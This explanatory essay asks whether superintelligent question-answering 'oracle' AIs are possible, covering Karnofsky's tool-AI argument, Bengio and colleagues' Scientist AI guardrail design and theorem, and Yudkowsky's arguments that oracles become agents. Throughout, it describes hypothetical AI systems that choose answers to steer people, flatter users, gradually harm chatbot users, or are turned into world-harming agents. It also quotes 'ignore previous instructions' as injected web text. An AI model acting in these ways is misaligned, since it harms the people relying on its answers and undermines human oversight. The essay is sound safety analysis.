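# Superintelligent oracles: whether they are possible and how far current AI is from them

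## What an oracle is and what would make one superintelligent

In AI research, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. It affects the world only through its answers, which people can act on or ignore. A superintelligent oracle would give far better answers than groups of the best human experts on nearly every subject. Researchers disagree about whether engineers could build one, whether it would remain an oracle, and how far the systems of late 2026 fall short of it.

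Suppose a doctor asks three systems what will cure a patient whose infection resists the usual antibiotics. The first displays a table of drugs with doses, side effects and laboratory results, and the doctor chooses from it. This is tool AI, software that computes and displays options and leaves a person to act. The second system is an oracle. It answers that a particular pair of drugs has an 80% chance of clearing the infection within ten days, and gives reasons. The third orders the drugs, reads the blood tests as they come in and raises the dose when the fever doesn't fall. It is an agent, a system that chooses outputs or actions for the results they bring about.

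Many oracles would contain a predictor, which assigns probabilities to statements or to the next piece of data. For example, it might assign a probability of 0.8 to the statement "these two drugs will clear the infection within ten days". A few lines of code can run a thousand candidate treatments through the predictor and print the one most likely to work. Together, the predictor and the code work as an oracle. If a few more lines send the chosen treatment to the pharmacy, the same predictor becomes part of an agent. Code that calls a model repeatedly, gives it tools or acts on its outputs is called a scaffold.

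### A matter of degree

No definition of "agent" is generally accepted. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement to the 1970s, when the term entered computer science. They treat "agenticness" as a matter of degree on five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behavior, and temporal coherence (consistent memory, context and intent over time). The AI companies they quote also disagree. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic reserves the word for systems in which a language model directs its own processes and tool use.

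A chatbot with web search is hard to classify as an oracle or an agent. Given the resistant infection, it searches, reads the results, refines its query, and answers after a dozen rounds. By Anthropic's wording this looks like an agent, since the model decides what to look up next. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 deployed agents, draws the line elsewhere. It requires significant degrees of autonomy, goal complexity, generality and direct interaction with the environment. In practice that means the system can reliably make at least three tool calls on its own and has write access to a computer. The index excludes chatbots with web search because they mainly retrieve and summarize. A dozen searches would meet the tool-call requirement, so the chatbot stays on the oracle side because it only reads the web.

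Even searching the web can change it. Some shopping sites turn every search query into a permanent web page, including queries that match no product, according to a passage from Anthropic quoted in *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026). Anthropic noticed this because AI systems taking a web-search test were slowly leaving their queries on the public internet. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents* proposes mapping all the web services that keep such traces. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, observed that a spinning hard drive exerts a gravitational pull on everything around it, so no physical machine can have zero side effects. "Only through its answers" therefore has to mean something weaker, roughly that the system has no other effects that are large enough to matter or that it selects.

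How much a system acts is also partly its builder's choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sketches how the same model, given the same tools and user request, would run at five levels of autonomy with no change in ability. At the lowest level the user operates the system directly, and at the highest the user only observes.

A system can be both an oracle and an agent. The definition of an oracle concerns the channels through which a system can affect anything, while the definition of an agent concerns why it produces one output rather than another. A system confined to text could still choose its sentences for their effect on what readers do next. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that one may view even a question-answering oracle as an agent that acts on its environment indirectly. A doctor who reads "80%" in an oracle's answer can't tell from the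 number whether it is an honest estimate or was chosen to influence the doctor's decision. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) base their whole proposal on the distinction between honestly predicting what agents will do and making predictions in order to influence outcomes.

An oracle can also influence events without a goal. A performative prediction is one that, when published, changes the chance of what it predicts. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can start a run that makes it fail, even if the forecasting system has no stake in the bank.

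### Where the word comes from

The word "oracle" had a different meaning before the AI proposal. In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, Turing (1938) imagined "a kind of oracle" that could settle any question in a class that includes Fermat's last theorem and the Riemann hypothesis. He specified nothing further about it except that it "cannot be a machine", but he did describe a machine that consults one. This machine follows an ordinary table of instructions until it enters a special state. It then passes a formula to the oracle and moves to one of two next states, depending on whether the formula has a particular property.

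Turing then proved that there are still questions such machines cannot answer. Suppose one of them could determine, for every machine of the same type, whether that machine prints binary digits forever. Then somebody could build another machine of this type that goes through the list of machines that print forever and prints, as its nth digit, the opposite of the nth machine's nth digit. The new machine also prints forever, so it is on the list, and at its own position it would have to print the opposite of the digit it prints. This is a contradiction, so no machine of this type can determine which machines of the type print forever.

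An AI oracle shares little with Turing's oracle except the name. It is a machine, it makes mistakes, and it takes questions in ordinary language. One reader of GreaterWrong's *Oracle*, a wiki entry on the AI sense, complained that borrowing the name suggests a misunderstanding of computer science. The complaint seems fair, but the name stuck. It had also been borrowed once before. HOPL's *The Oracle*, an entry in an online history of programming languages, describes a question-answering program that Antony Phillips wrote at MIT in 1960, famous for its failure message "(THE ORACLE DOES NOT KNOW)".

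By 2008 the idea of an AI oracle was familiar enough that Yudkowsky wrote about people reinventing it. He replied that a system must search hard to find right answers among the vast number of wrong ones, and that this search is already the pursuit of a goal. He concluded that making an oracle work as its proposers imagine is a large unsolved problem, though not that building one is impossible. In the comments he named the philosopher Nick Bostrom as someone who thought the idea might be important. Another commenter expected machines that forecast the next observation to arrive before machines that answer questions.

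LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on the forum where much of this discussion took place, credits Bostrom with the name. It also records an early taxonomy that sorts oracles into advisors, question-answerers and predictors. Under that taxonomy, a machine that only informs and has no goals is not an AI. If "AI" means "goal-directed agent", then every AI oracle is an agent by definition. Later work mostly treats whether an oracle must be an agent as an open question.

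Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom gave the standard definition of an oracle in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. They concluded that oracles are probably safer than unrestricted AI but still dangerous. The same year, Holden Karnofsky, then a charity evaluator, argued for tools over agents. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compared oracles with three other types of AI: tools; genies, which carry out a command and wait for the next; and sovereigns, which pursue long-range aims on their own.

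Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to part of Bostrom's book, notes that Bostrom's term "oracle" covers two possible designs, a tool that is not agent-like and a rational agent that can act only by answering. Grace arranged Bostrom's types by how goal-directed a system is and how much control people keep over what it does. Less human control usually requires more goal-directedness, since a machine that people direct less has to direct itself more. Grace described one exception, a program that reads scientific papers all day and writes good popular books without supervision and without optimizing for anything.

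### How high the bar is

Bostrom's best-known definition of superintelligence covers any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". In a Gresham College lecture, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) quotes a looser version, in which a superintelligence would "greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". Wilks adds that Bostrom concedes this is vague, and explains that the word "many" is needed because machines have beaten people at arithmetic for generations and at chess for decades. Bostrom counts the pocket calculator as a narrow superintelligent oracle.

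The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026, since revised) sets a much stricter standard. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that roughly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. A system that matches experts on every task without surpassing them on any falls between the two.

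Human ability changes, though, because people with better technology can do more. At the extreme, a group of people could match a superintelligence on any task by building one and asking it. Genewein and colleagues therefore use a fixed comparison: a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI must reliably outperform this group, and do so perhaps ten or more times faster. For the doctor's question, it would need to produce a better answer in about a year than an entire research field would in a decade. A system could outperform every individual doctor alive and still not meet this standard.

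The reason AlphaFold doesn't qualify is easiest to see in the formula behind the report's idea of general intelligence, the Legg–Hutter score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the system, μ is a task, V is the reward the system can expect to collect on that task, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the task. The sum runs over every computable task, and each extra bit of program length halves a task's weight. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, each do very well on a tiny set of tasks and earn almost nothing on the rest. Nobody can compute the score exactly, and Genewein and colleagues use it only as a rough guide.

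The formula rates agents by the rewards they collect, so it is an odd fit for a machine that only answers questions. An oracle needs to excel only at tasks that consist entirely of giving an answer. These include most of science, medicine, law, engineering and history, but not fixing a pipe or running a company. An oracle could be superintelligent in the relevant sense without being able to do either.

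### How language models learn to answer

Language models are the closest existing systems to a general oracle, and developers train them in stages. In pretraining, an algorithm runs an enormous fixed body of text through the model, which assigns probabilities to the next fragment at every step. When the prediction is off, the algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons, to make the correct fragment a little more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this process uses billions or trillions of examples and takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips weeks or months. The resulting base model is a predictor in the strict sense. It continues the doctor's question in some likely way, which might be an answer or more questions from the same exam paper.

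Reinforcement learning changes this: a person or a program scores the model's outputs, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. When the scores come from human preferences, the model drifts toward answers that people like. For mathematics and code, developers often use a program that checks the result, so training rewards correct answers. Developers then build a system by combining the model with search, filters and a chat window, and sometimes with a scaffold that lets it plan and pursue goals. The *International AI Safety Report* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which contains several models.

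Pretraining and training on human ratings may both give models goals that nobody intended. Bengio and colleagues suspect that pretraining on human writing leads models to imitate human drives, and that rewards from human raters make the problem worse by selecting outputs for their effect on the raters. Their design, Scientist AI, is an attempt to train a predictor without either influence.

### Five measures of distance

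It helps to split the distance between a given system and a superintelligent oracle into five parts, because a single score would hide most of what matters.

Breadth is the range of subjects on which the oracle's answers are better than those of experts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the performance of current systems as jagged, with excellent results on difficult tests but failures at some basic tasks.

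New discovery means producing answers that no person had before. A system could pass every examination ever written without adding anything to human knowledge. Such a system would not meet the Google DeepMind standard, because a field of experts will discover a good deal in ten years. And if no existing drug works on the patient's infection, the right answer has to be a new drug.

An oracle needs to be calibrated as well as accurate. Its stated confidence should match how often it is right, so that out of a thousand answers given at 80% confidence, about eight hundred are correct. Calibration alone is not enough, since a weather service that announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated but useless. An accurate oracle still needs it because, once answers go beyond what experts can check, the stated confidence may be the user's only way to tell good answers from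 bad.

Bengio and colleagues define honest answers as calibrated, fair and non-strategic. The data, the model and its starting assumptions determine the answer, and the answer's effects play no part. A system can be honest by this definition and still be wrong. Calibration is already considered alongside accuracy, so the separate question under honesty is whether the system gives its best estimate or an answer chosen for its effects.

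The last measure is whether the oracle has goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor "disinterested" when it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. This is a separate property from honesty. A system with goals might answer truthfully for years because truthful answers serve them. If flattery earned reward in training, a system might also keep flattering its users out of something like habit, even with no goals at all.

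Breadth, discovery and accuracy help determine whether a system is superintelligent, while honesty and the absence of goals help determine whether it is an oracle. A system can improve greatly on one group while staying the same or getting worse on the other.

### Three senses of "possible"

People who argue over whether a superintelligent oracle is possible are often asking different questions. One is whether physics or mathematics rules it out. Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that machine intelligence would level off near the human level, at least for large collections of AI systems working together. They also insist that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. The theoretical best agent under the Legg–Hutter score is uncomputable, so real machines can only approach it. These limits are compatible with the definition, which requires answers that are far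 better than people's but not perfect.

It is harder to tell whether engineers can build a superintelligent oracle with the data and training methods they have or could invent, because an argument that one could exist doesn't show how to build it. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, their training process is unlikely to yield a dangerous predictor. But one of its main steps, marking each piece of training text as either a fact or somebody's claim, has so far only been specified as a list of requirements, without a finished algorithm.

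Whether someone who had a superintelligent oracle would keep using it as one depends on people and competition at least as much as on machines. In 2008, a commenter on *Dreams of Friendliness* argued that advice keeps a slow human in the loop, while somebody else will be building systems that act. Grace made a similar point about cost, that close oversight might be well worth paying for as protection against catastrophe and still make the overseen systems too expensive to compete. Bostrom's types can also more or less emulate one another, so an owner who tires of reading answers and carrying them out by hand could add a scaffold to the same model.

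## The case that answering can be separated from acting

In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky asked why a machine that could work out the best action would also have to take it. He was on the phone with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped to found Skype, and they were discussing the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied the dangers of advanced AI. If a computer could calculate what the world would look like after each possible action, Karnofsky said, its designers could have it report the results and stop there. The record that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) made of the call and the emails after it includes his sketch of such a program:

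```
$prediction = prediction_function($data, $hypothetical_action);
print $prediction;
```

The first line computes the consequences of an action someone is considering, such as giving a patient two particular drugs together. The second line displays the answer on a screen, and then the program ends.

Karnofsky thought a program like this could become superhuman very suddenly. Once people worked out how to make machines do arithmetic, the machines surpassed them almost overnight, without rewriting their own code. If people came to understand equally well how to turn data into predictions, a computer running that procedure might surpass them at prediction in the same way. It would still only process data on its existing hardware and report the result.

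Karnofsky's everyday example was Google Maps. The user types in a destination, and the software returns a route and a map for checking each stage. If the route looks wrong, the user can add a constraint, such as a road to take, and get a new one. Somebody still has to drive the car. Google Maps is far better than Karnofsky at planning routes, yet it has no "utility" that it seeks to maximize. He published the argument in a 2012 essay, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. A forum post, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, reproduces the relevant part, in which he objects that the institute seemed to neglect the difference between tools and agents. Karnofsky's tool had no intentions, so it didn't need to be locked up or given good ones. Other people at the time pictured an oracle as either a hostile mind locked in a box or a mind carefully built to want to be helpful.

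One of Tallinn's two main worries was that the calculation itself might do damage, for instance by converting the planet into computing hardware to get a better answer. Karnofsky's two lines mostly avoid that danger, since nothing in them acquires hardware. Tallinn's other worry, which was harder to answer, was that somebody could write a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the oracle for which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, and then sends it. Karnofsky agreed that the predictor would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. But he was more worried about a person using it to take over the world than about a runaway master program. He wrote that hooking a car up to Google Maps was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". That remark now looks wrong, since connecting language models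 to tools that act has become an industry.

Karnofsky also expected people to write the prediction function themselves, once they understood what intelligence consists of. He pointed to chess, where programmers had mostly written the winning algorithms by hand instead of letting a program teach itself from the rules. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero did teach itself from the rules, and the prediction function inside a language model also comes from training. This matters for his argument because an engineer who writes a function line by line can see that it contains no goal, while an engineer who trains one has to ask what the training selected for.

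### Where a model's ability comes from

The computer scientist Boaz Barak answers that training selects language models almost entirely for prediction. His *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023) starts with physical strength. Barak is much weaker than the athlete Olga Liashchuk, who can carry a 300-kilogram yoke 24 meters in under 20 seconds, but when he drives a forklift he is stronger than she is. If strength means what somebody can get done, it belongs to the driver and forklift together, and the forklift can supply nearly all of it without choosing where anything goes.

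Barak thinks pretrained models can supply intelligence in the same way. Many problems can be rephrased as continuing a sequence. For example, a model that could read all of last year's physics papers and predict the next one well would have to know a lot of physics, though it would have no project of its own. Barak estimates that 99.9% of the computation behind a system like GPT-3.5 went into predicting text that already existed. Training involves trillions of small corrections, and he argues that nobody could collect that many by letting a model act in the world and waiting for rewards. A stock-trading agent built on GPT-4 would then be a very large forklift with a small amount of adaptation. Since many agents can be built on the same model, he thinks a world of many competing agents is more likely than one with a single dominant machine.

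One commenter on the post replied that enough training on prediction would eventually produce agency anyway, especially if the text included records of what earlier versions of the model had done, and that a predictor is very easy to turn into an agent. Barak accepted that people would build agents and that agents would be useful. His claim about specialization was that static data is the most efficient source of intelligence, even for a system that ends up acting.

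The 99.9% figure is from 2023, and the share is probably lower for models that have since had long reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. The share of computation also can't show whether a model has goals. A steering wheel is a tiny part of a forklift's weight but controls where it goes, and a short final stage of training could similarly set a model's goals. Barak's argument does support the claim that a system can get most of its ability to answer without acting, but it leaves open whether a predictor trained on human writing has picked up human aims along with human knowledge.

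### The Scientist AI design

Scientist AI, proposed by a group around Yoshua Bengio and his nonprofit LawZero, is the most developed design for an oracle that doesn't act. The group's 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divides agency into intelligence, affordances (the ability to do things in the world) and goal-directedness. It argues that an AI needs all three to be dangerous in the way people fear, so removing one should prevent that danger. Scientist AI limits affordances to outputting probabilities, and it is meant to keep the knowledge while removing goal-directedness altogether.

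Under the 2025 definition, a system has a goal if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A program that learns from examples to sort scans into "tumor" and "no tumor" has no such preference, but it would have one if its designer counted each tumor example twice.

Bengio and colleagues give the full design in their 2026 paper, which contains definitions and proofs but no experiments. An invented medical dispute shows how the parts fit together. The disputed claim, X, is that adding drug B to drug A cures more patients with a particular infection than drug A alone. The company that makes drug B asserted X in a brochure. Doctors who ran a trial with 60 patients reported that X was true, but doctors who ran a later trial with 900 patients reported that it was false.

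**Rewriting the sources.** An ordinary language model would train on the sentence X wherever it appeared. In Scientist AI, software first turns each source into a record that is true even if the source is wrong. The brochure becomes "The maker of drug B stated in a 2021 brochure: X", with the source, venue and date attached. The two trial reports become the same kind of record. The software records only direct measurements, the outputs of programs that somebody has run, and proven statements as plain facts. For example, a laboratory reading of how many bacteria survived in a dish could count as a fact, but the doctors' conclusion from it would be a claim. When in doubt, the software treats a sentence as a claim.

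Treating text as a record of what somebody said also handles sentences that are neither true nor false. Bengio and colleagues use the examples "Hello!" and "Red is the best color". "Hello!" is not a fact about the world, but it is a fact that Yoshua Bengio said it. They expect this approach to give some protection from hostile text too. If a web page contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the predictor receives them as a record of what somebody wrote rather than as a command.

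**Treating the truth of X as hidden.** The data now contain no direct statement that X is true or false. The design therefore adds a hidden variable, "X is true", and requires the predictor to use it when explaining why people wrote what they wrote. Suppose the predictor has learned, from many other brochures and trials, how likely each record would be in either case:

| Record | Chance if X is true | Chance if X is false | Effect on the odds of X |
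| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The maker asserted X | 95% | 90% | multiplied by 1.06 |
| The small trial's doctors reported X | 60% | 20% | multiplied by 3 |
| The large trial's doctors reported that X was false | 10% | 70% | divided by 7 |

If X starts at even odds, and the three records are independent given whether X is true, the final odds of X are about 0.45 to 1, a probability of 31%. The brochure hardly changes the odds, because a company would praise its own drug either way. A model that merely imitated its sources would have two documents in favor of X and one against it.

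**Training toward the posterior.** The 31% is a Bayesian posterior, the probability that remains after updating a starting belief on all the evidence. In Bengio and colleagues' notation the target is

P_n(·) = P_0(· | D_n)

where D_n is the fixed set of n rewritten records and P_0 is the prior, the belief before any data. They suggest a prior that favors causal explanations with short descriptions. No computer can work out this posterior exactly for every statement in English, so a neural network, Q, learns to approximate it. Their central requirement is a loss, a measure of error, that equals zero only when Q matches P_n on every question. Part of the pressure comes from inconsistency. If Q gives X a probability of 31% and "X is false" a probability of 80%, at least one of the numbers is wrong, and training can discover this without anyone knowing whether the drug works.

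Q would have to learn language from the rewritten records, because starting from an existing language model would bring back the habits the rewriting was supposed to remove. The group argues that Q loses nothing in principle this way, since a predictor with records of who wrote what can also work out which word an author is likely to write next. Q also keeps no memory between questions, so the same question with the same context gets the same answer, regardless of who asked the previous one.

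**Proposing intermediate statements.** The network can answer at once, by something like intuition, or with help from a second model, the Explainer. The Explainer proposes statements that might bear on the question, and Q estimates how likely they are to be true. For X it might propose S: "The bacteria in the larger trial were already resistant to drug B." Suppose Q gives S a probability of 40%. If S is true, the large trial says little about patients with other strains, and Q puts X at 55%. If S is false, Q puts X at 15%. The average is

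0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.31

which agrees with the first calculation. If the quick answer had been 70%, the disagreement would count as an error and training would reduce it. A doctor can also read S and go and check it. The Explainer contributes only suggestions, so an eloquent but false one should do little harm as long as Q rates it as improbable.

**Keeping consequences out of training.** Under consequence-invariant training, developers can't choose between versions of the predictor Q by what their answers brought about, because that would gradually select for answers that influence events. If a hospital uses Q for a year and finds that one version's answers led to more cures than another's, that can't be the reason for keeping it. Even the choice among saved copies of Q has to rest on the fixed data. The year's results can enter the dataset for a later training run as ordinary records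 of what happened. Q may predict any consequences, including those of publishing its own answers.

Bengio and colleagues express this as a mathematical symmetry. For any reshuffling of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, training must treat a predictor and its reshuffled counterpart identically. This formalizes the 2025 definition of a goal, since a process that favors one of two equally likely futures violates the symmetry.

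Their example is a counter that moves one step left or right at each tick. The predictor publishes the probability of a step to the right, and any value it publishes between one quarter and three quarters becomes the true probability. This is an extreme case of performative prediction. Accuracy therefore doesn't determine which of these values it publishes. A predictor with the goal of reaching position 5 could publish high numbers whenever the counter was below 5 and low numbers whenever it was above. A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this, because left and right are mirror images and any pull toward 5 has to come with an equal pull toward −5. The rule still allows a predictor to steer the counter to zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

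**Deciding whether to release the answer.** The scaffold sends questions to Q and handles the replies. It can also search databases, but new documents must go through the same rewriting before Q receives them. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold queries Q about a harmful event H that the designers have specified, such as a wave of avoidable deaths from the infection. It compares the probability of H if it releases the answer with the probability if it withholds it, and measures the difference in log-odds, which for a probability p is ln(p/(1−p)). If releasing "31%" would raise the probability of H from 1% to 1.1%, the log-odds rise by about 0.10. With a threshold of 0.2, the doctor gets the answer. If the probability would rise to 2%, the log-odds rise by 0.70 and the guardrail withholds the answer.

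So the system does take consequences into account, but only at this last step, in code that people can inspect and change. The guardrail is built on the assumption that withholding an answer is safe. That may not be true when a doctor has a dying patient, and Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis.

### The theorem

A perfectly trained Q would equal the posterior and have no agenda. Real training stops short of perfection, and an imperfect predictor might have errors that happen to serve a harmful plan. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set amount, compared with a system that never answers. This limit applies to the whole history of answers, since many releases that look harmless one at a time could add up. Their theorem bounds the chance that training produces such a predictor:

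P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell and C_bad are defined by sorting all possible predictors into bands of roughly equal loss, so that the predictors in each band are about equally far from the posterior. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C_bad is the most by which training can multiply the fraction of dangerous predictors within a band.

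Suppose that at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and that training can make dangerous ones at most C_bad = 1,000 times more common. Then the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most 1,000 × 10⁻⁹, or one in a million. If C_bad is a billion instead, the bound is 1, which is no restriction because every probability is at most 1.

The proof is short. Before training, the dangerous fraction of each band is at most R_shell. Training multiplies that fraction by at most C_bad, so afterward it is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall dangerous fraction is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed this bound either. The only difficulty is showing that C_bad and R_shell are small.

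For R_shell, the argument is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine Q as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually make healthy users severely ill. Q might have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users to allow this, which is 10,000 errors in the same direction. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

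They say that the number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number is so small almost entirely because it treats the errors as independent. A network that has learned a slightly wrong concept of manipulation could make all 10,000 errors from that one mistake, and then the fraction might be closer to 1% than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They discuss a general version of this problem in an appendix. Their sparsity estimate can break down if the harmful errors lie in directions where the network can vary greatly with little increase in loss, and nobody knows whether they do.

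The argument for a small C_bad is that training has no signal that favors harm. Dangerous predictors could become more common only if they shared some feature that training favors for other reasons. This argument is plausible, but it depends on consequence-invariance, because a reward for real-world results could make C_bad enormous. The group suggests testing the argument by checking whether quantities the training algorithm can use, such as gradients, reveal which predictors belong to a stand-in for the dangerous set.

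Nobody can compute either number in practice. Researchers could refute a claimed value of R_shell by training many predictors and finding too many dangerous ones in some band, but a failed search wouldn't prove that the value was right. Bengio and colleagues also offer a weaker result that doesn't need the assumption about C_bad. Q approaches the posterior as computation increases, so if the posterior with its guardrail is safe, the trained system is safe in the limit. This result doesn't cover the predictors that training produces before then.

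### What the design assumes and leaves out

Much of the design depends on the still unfinished rewriting step, because outside mathematics and the laboratory almost every record will be a claim. The predictor then has to learn what "X is true" means from how well it explains, as a hidden variable, what people say. It could learn something slightly different, such as "most specialists would accept X". The two agree nearly everywhere in the data but differ where specialists are wrong, and those are the questions on which a superintelligent oracle would have to do better than specialists.

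Bengio and colleagues expect a model to interpret a statement X as "X is true" rather than "specialists would accept X", because truth is the simpler explanation of the data. One fact about a drug can account for trial results, laboratory measurements and doctors' opinions in several languages, while "specialists would accept X" doesn't explain the measurements. They present this as an assumption to test, for instance by asking the model about both "X" and "doctors say X" and checking that the answers differ when they should. The reasoning seems strongest in fields with plenty of measurements, like medicine. It is weaker in history or politics, where there are few measurements to distinguish the two interpretations.

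Accuracy, too, is guaranteed only in the limit of unlimited data and computation. As training continues, cases in which Q is confident but the posterior is uncertain should become rare among the questions people ask. They can still occur on unusual questions, such as one about a patient with a new strain or almost any request for a discovery.

The network might also hold beliefs that it can't put into words. Researchers call the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out internally "eliciting latent knowledge". The Explainer helps with beliefs that can be stated in a sentence. But if Q detected from a pattern in the blood tests that has no name that the drugs would fail, no statement would convey that belief to the doctor. Bengio and colleagues concede that they only partly solve this. They argue that a hidden process steering the answers would still have to produce coordinated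 errors, which the theorem is meant to make improbable.

The theorem also measures danger by the posterior, so it can't account for dangers absent from the data. If no record hints that the two drugs together damage the heart, neither the answer nor the guardrail will reflect it. The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes like this one, nor does it cover misuse, deliberately poisoned data, or interactions among several predictors. Somebody also still has to choose H. The group notes that a definition of harm that could withstand determined optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. They think a rougher one will do here, because the guardrail uses H and Q is never trained to avoid it.

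### The chess classifier

The 2025 paper contrasts a chess program, which has a goal because it prefers winning to losing, with a classifier, which has no goal. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the contrast was too sharp. The reader said they could easily train an AI that only classifies chess moves by quality. If its outputs were then called "moves" instead of "classifications", it would be a chess player, though nothing inside the model would have changed.

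A defender of the approach answered that what matters is how a system was trained. At one extreme, a system trained for years on a company's stock price, taking many actions a second, is almost bound to become a powerful agent. At the other extreme is a system whose training error depends directly on its outputs, regardless of what they go on to cause. The defender also proposed testing whether a system's outputs change when people plan to use them differently. An agent's outputs have to change because it is aiming at a result, while an oracle's stay the same because they depend only on something like truth.

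The chess classifier passes this test if it learned from a fixed collection of finished games. Adding one line of code that plays the highest-rated move makes it a strong player. If that line plays the lowest-rated move instead, the same ratings produce a player that loses on purpose, so the preference for winning is in that line of code. A model that wanted to win would have to start giving false ratings as soon as somebody made the change.

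The critic replied that people will use an oracle's answers in very obvious ways, such as asking what code to put in a robot and then putting it in the robot. The two sides are closer than this suggests, because *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* itself describes how a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal and carrying out the answers. This is the same setup as Tallinn's master program. Bengio and colleagues say that a system can be agentic even if the predictor inside it is not, and that any agency should come from outside the predictor, in code that people can audit.

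Answering can therefore be separate from acting within the component, even if it isn't in the product somebody builds around it. The separation is still useful in that case, because people would know where the goal was and could delete it. They may not want to, though, and Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that the pressure is toward building agents. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of agents built on their predictor to future work.

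## The case that a superintelligent oracle would become an agent or lose to one

People who doubt that a superintelligent oracle could exist, or that anyone would keep one, rely on four arguments that are easy to confuse. The first is that finding good answers takes planning, and that planning is already agency. The second is that agents will be more intelligent than systems that only answer questions. The third is that anyone who waits for a person to read the answers will lose to a competitor who doesn't. The fourth is that turning an oracle into an agent may be so easy that people will do it whether or not they need to. Any of these arguments could fail without affecting the others.

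### Finding the answer

In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky argued that answering a question looks effortless only because the optimization behind it is out of sight. Someone who answers "7:30" when asked the time doesn't seem to be pursuing a goal, but they bought a watch built for the purpose and learned as an infant to turn their head and look at things. An oracle would have to search for the answer, plan what to learn and, as he pictured it, improve its own code, so it would need goals just to decide how to think.

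Yudkowsky returned to the point in 2012 in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. Karnofsky had by then sketched a longer program, which went through every possible action, predicted the outcome of each, scored it against the user's request and reported the highest-scoring one. Yudkowsky pointed out that even Google Maps doesn't check every route. Planning software takes shortcuts, and for hard problems someone has to discover those shortcuts first. It's easy to check whether a series of moves solves a Rubik's Cube, but mathematicians took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. An oracle that outdid humanity on such problems would have to do original computer science.

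The argument needs three premises: that good answers to hard questions are too rare to find without a directed search, that a directed search pursues a goal, and that whatever pursues a goal is an agent. The first seems right, but the step from the second to the third is weak. A route planner has a goal in the sense that it searches for a short route, but shortness is a property of the answer, and the program would return the same route if nobody ever drove it. An agent selects outputs for the results they bring about, and a search through proofs or molecules can be extremely powerful without doing that. Yudkowsky anticipated this reply and considered it a quibble about terminology, since the optimization has to be there whatever it is called. But it matters what the search is optimizing. One of his examples of failure is an oracle that fills the universe with tiny users asking tiny, easy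 questions. That could happen only if the oracle's goal were a state of the world, such as a large number of answered questions.

Explaining the answer is harder to separate from agency. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why they should move a pawn, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations, so an oracle has to choose what to show. In Yudkowsky's formal version of "explain it to the user", the oracle predicts how well the user's beliefs would match reality after each possible explanation and picks the one that gives the best match. This selects an output for its effect on a person. He borrowed a commenter's example of how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the oracle replies that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the forecast accurate and removes the disease at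 no cost.

A designer can avoid this by selecting explanations only on whether they are true, not on how readers react, as the Scientist AI does. Some true answers will then be of no use to the people who asked for them.

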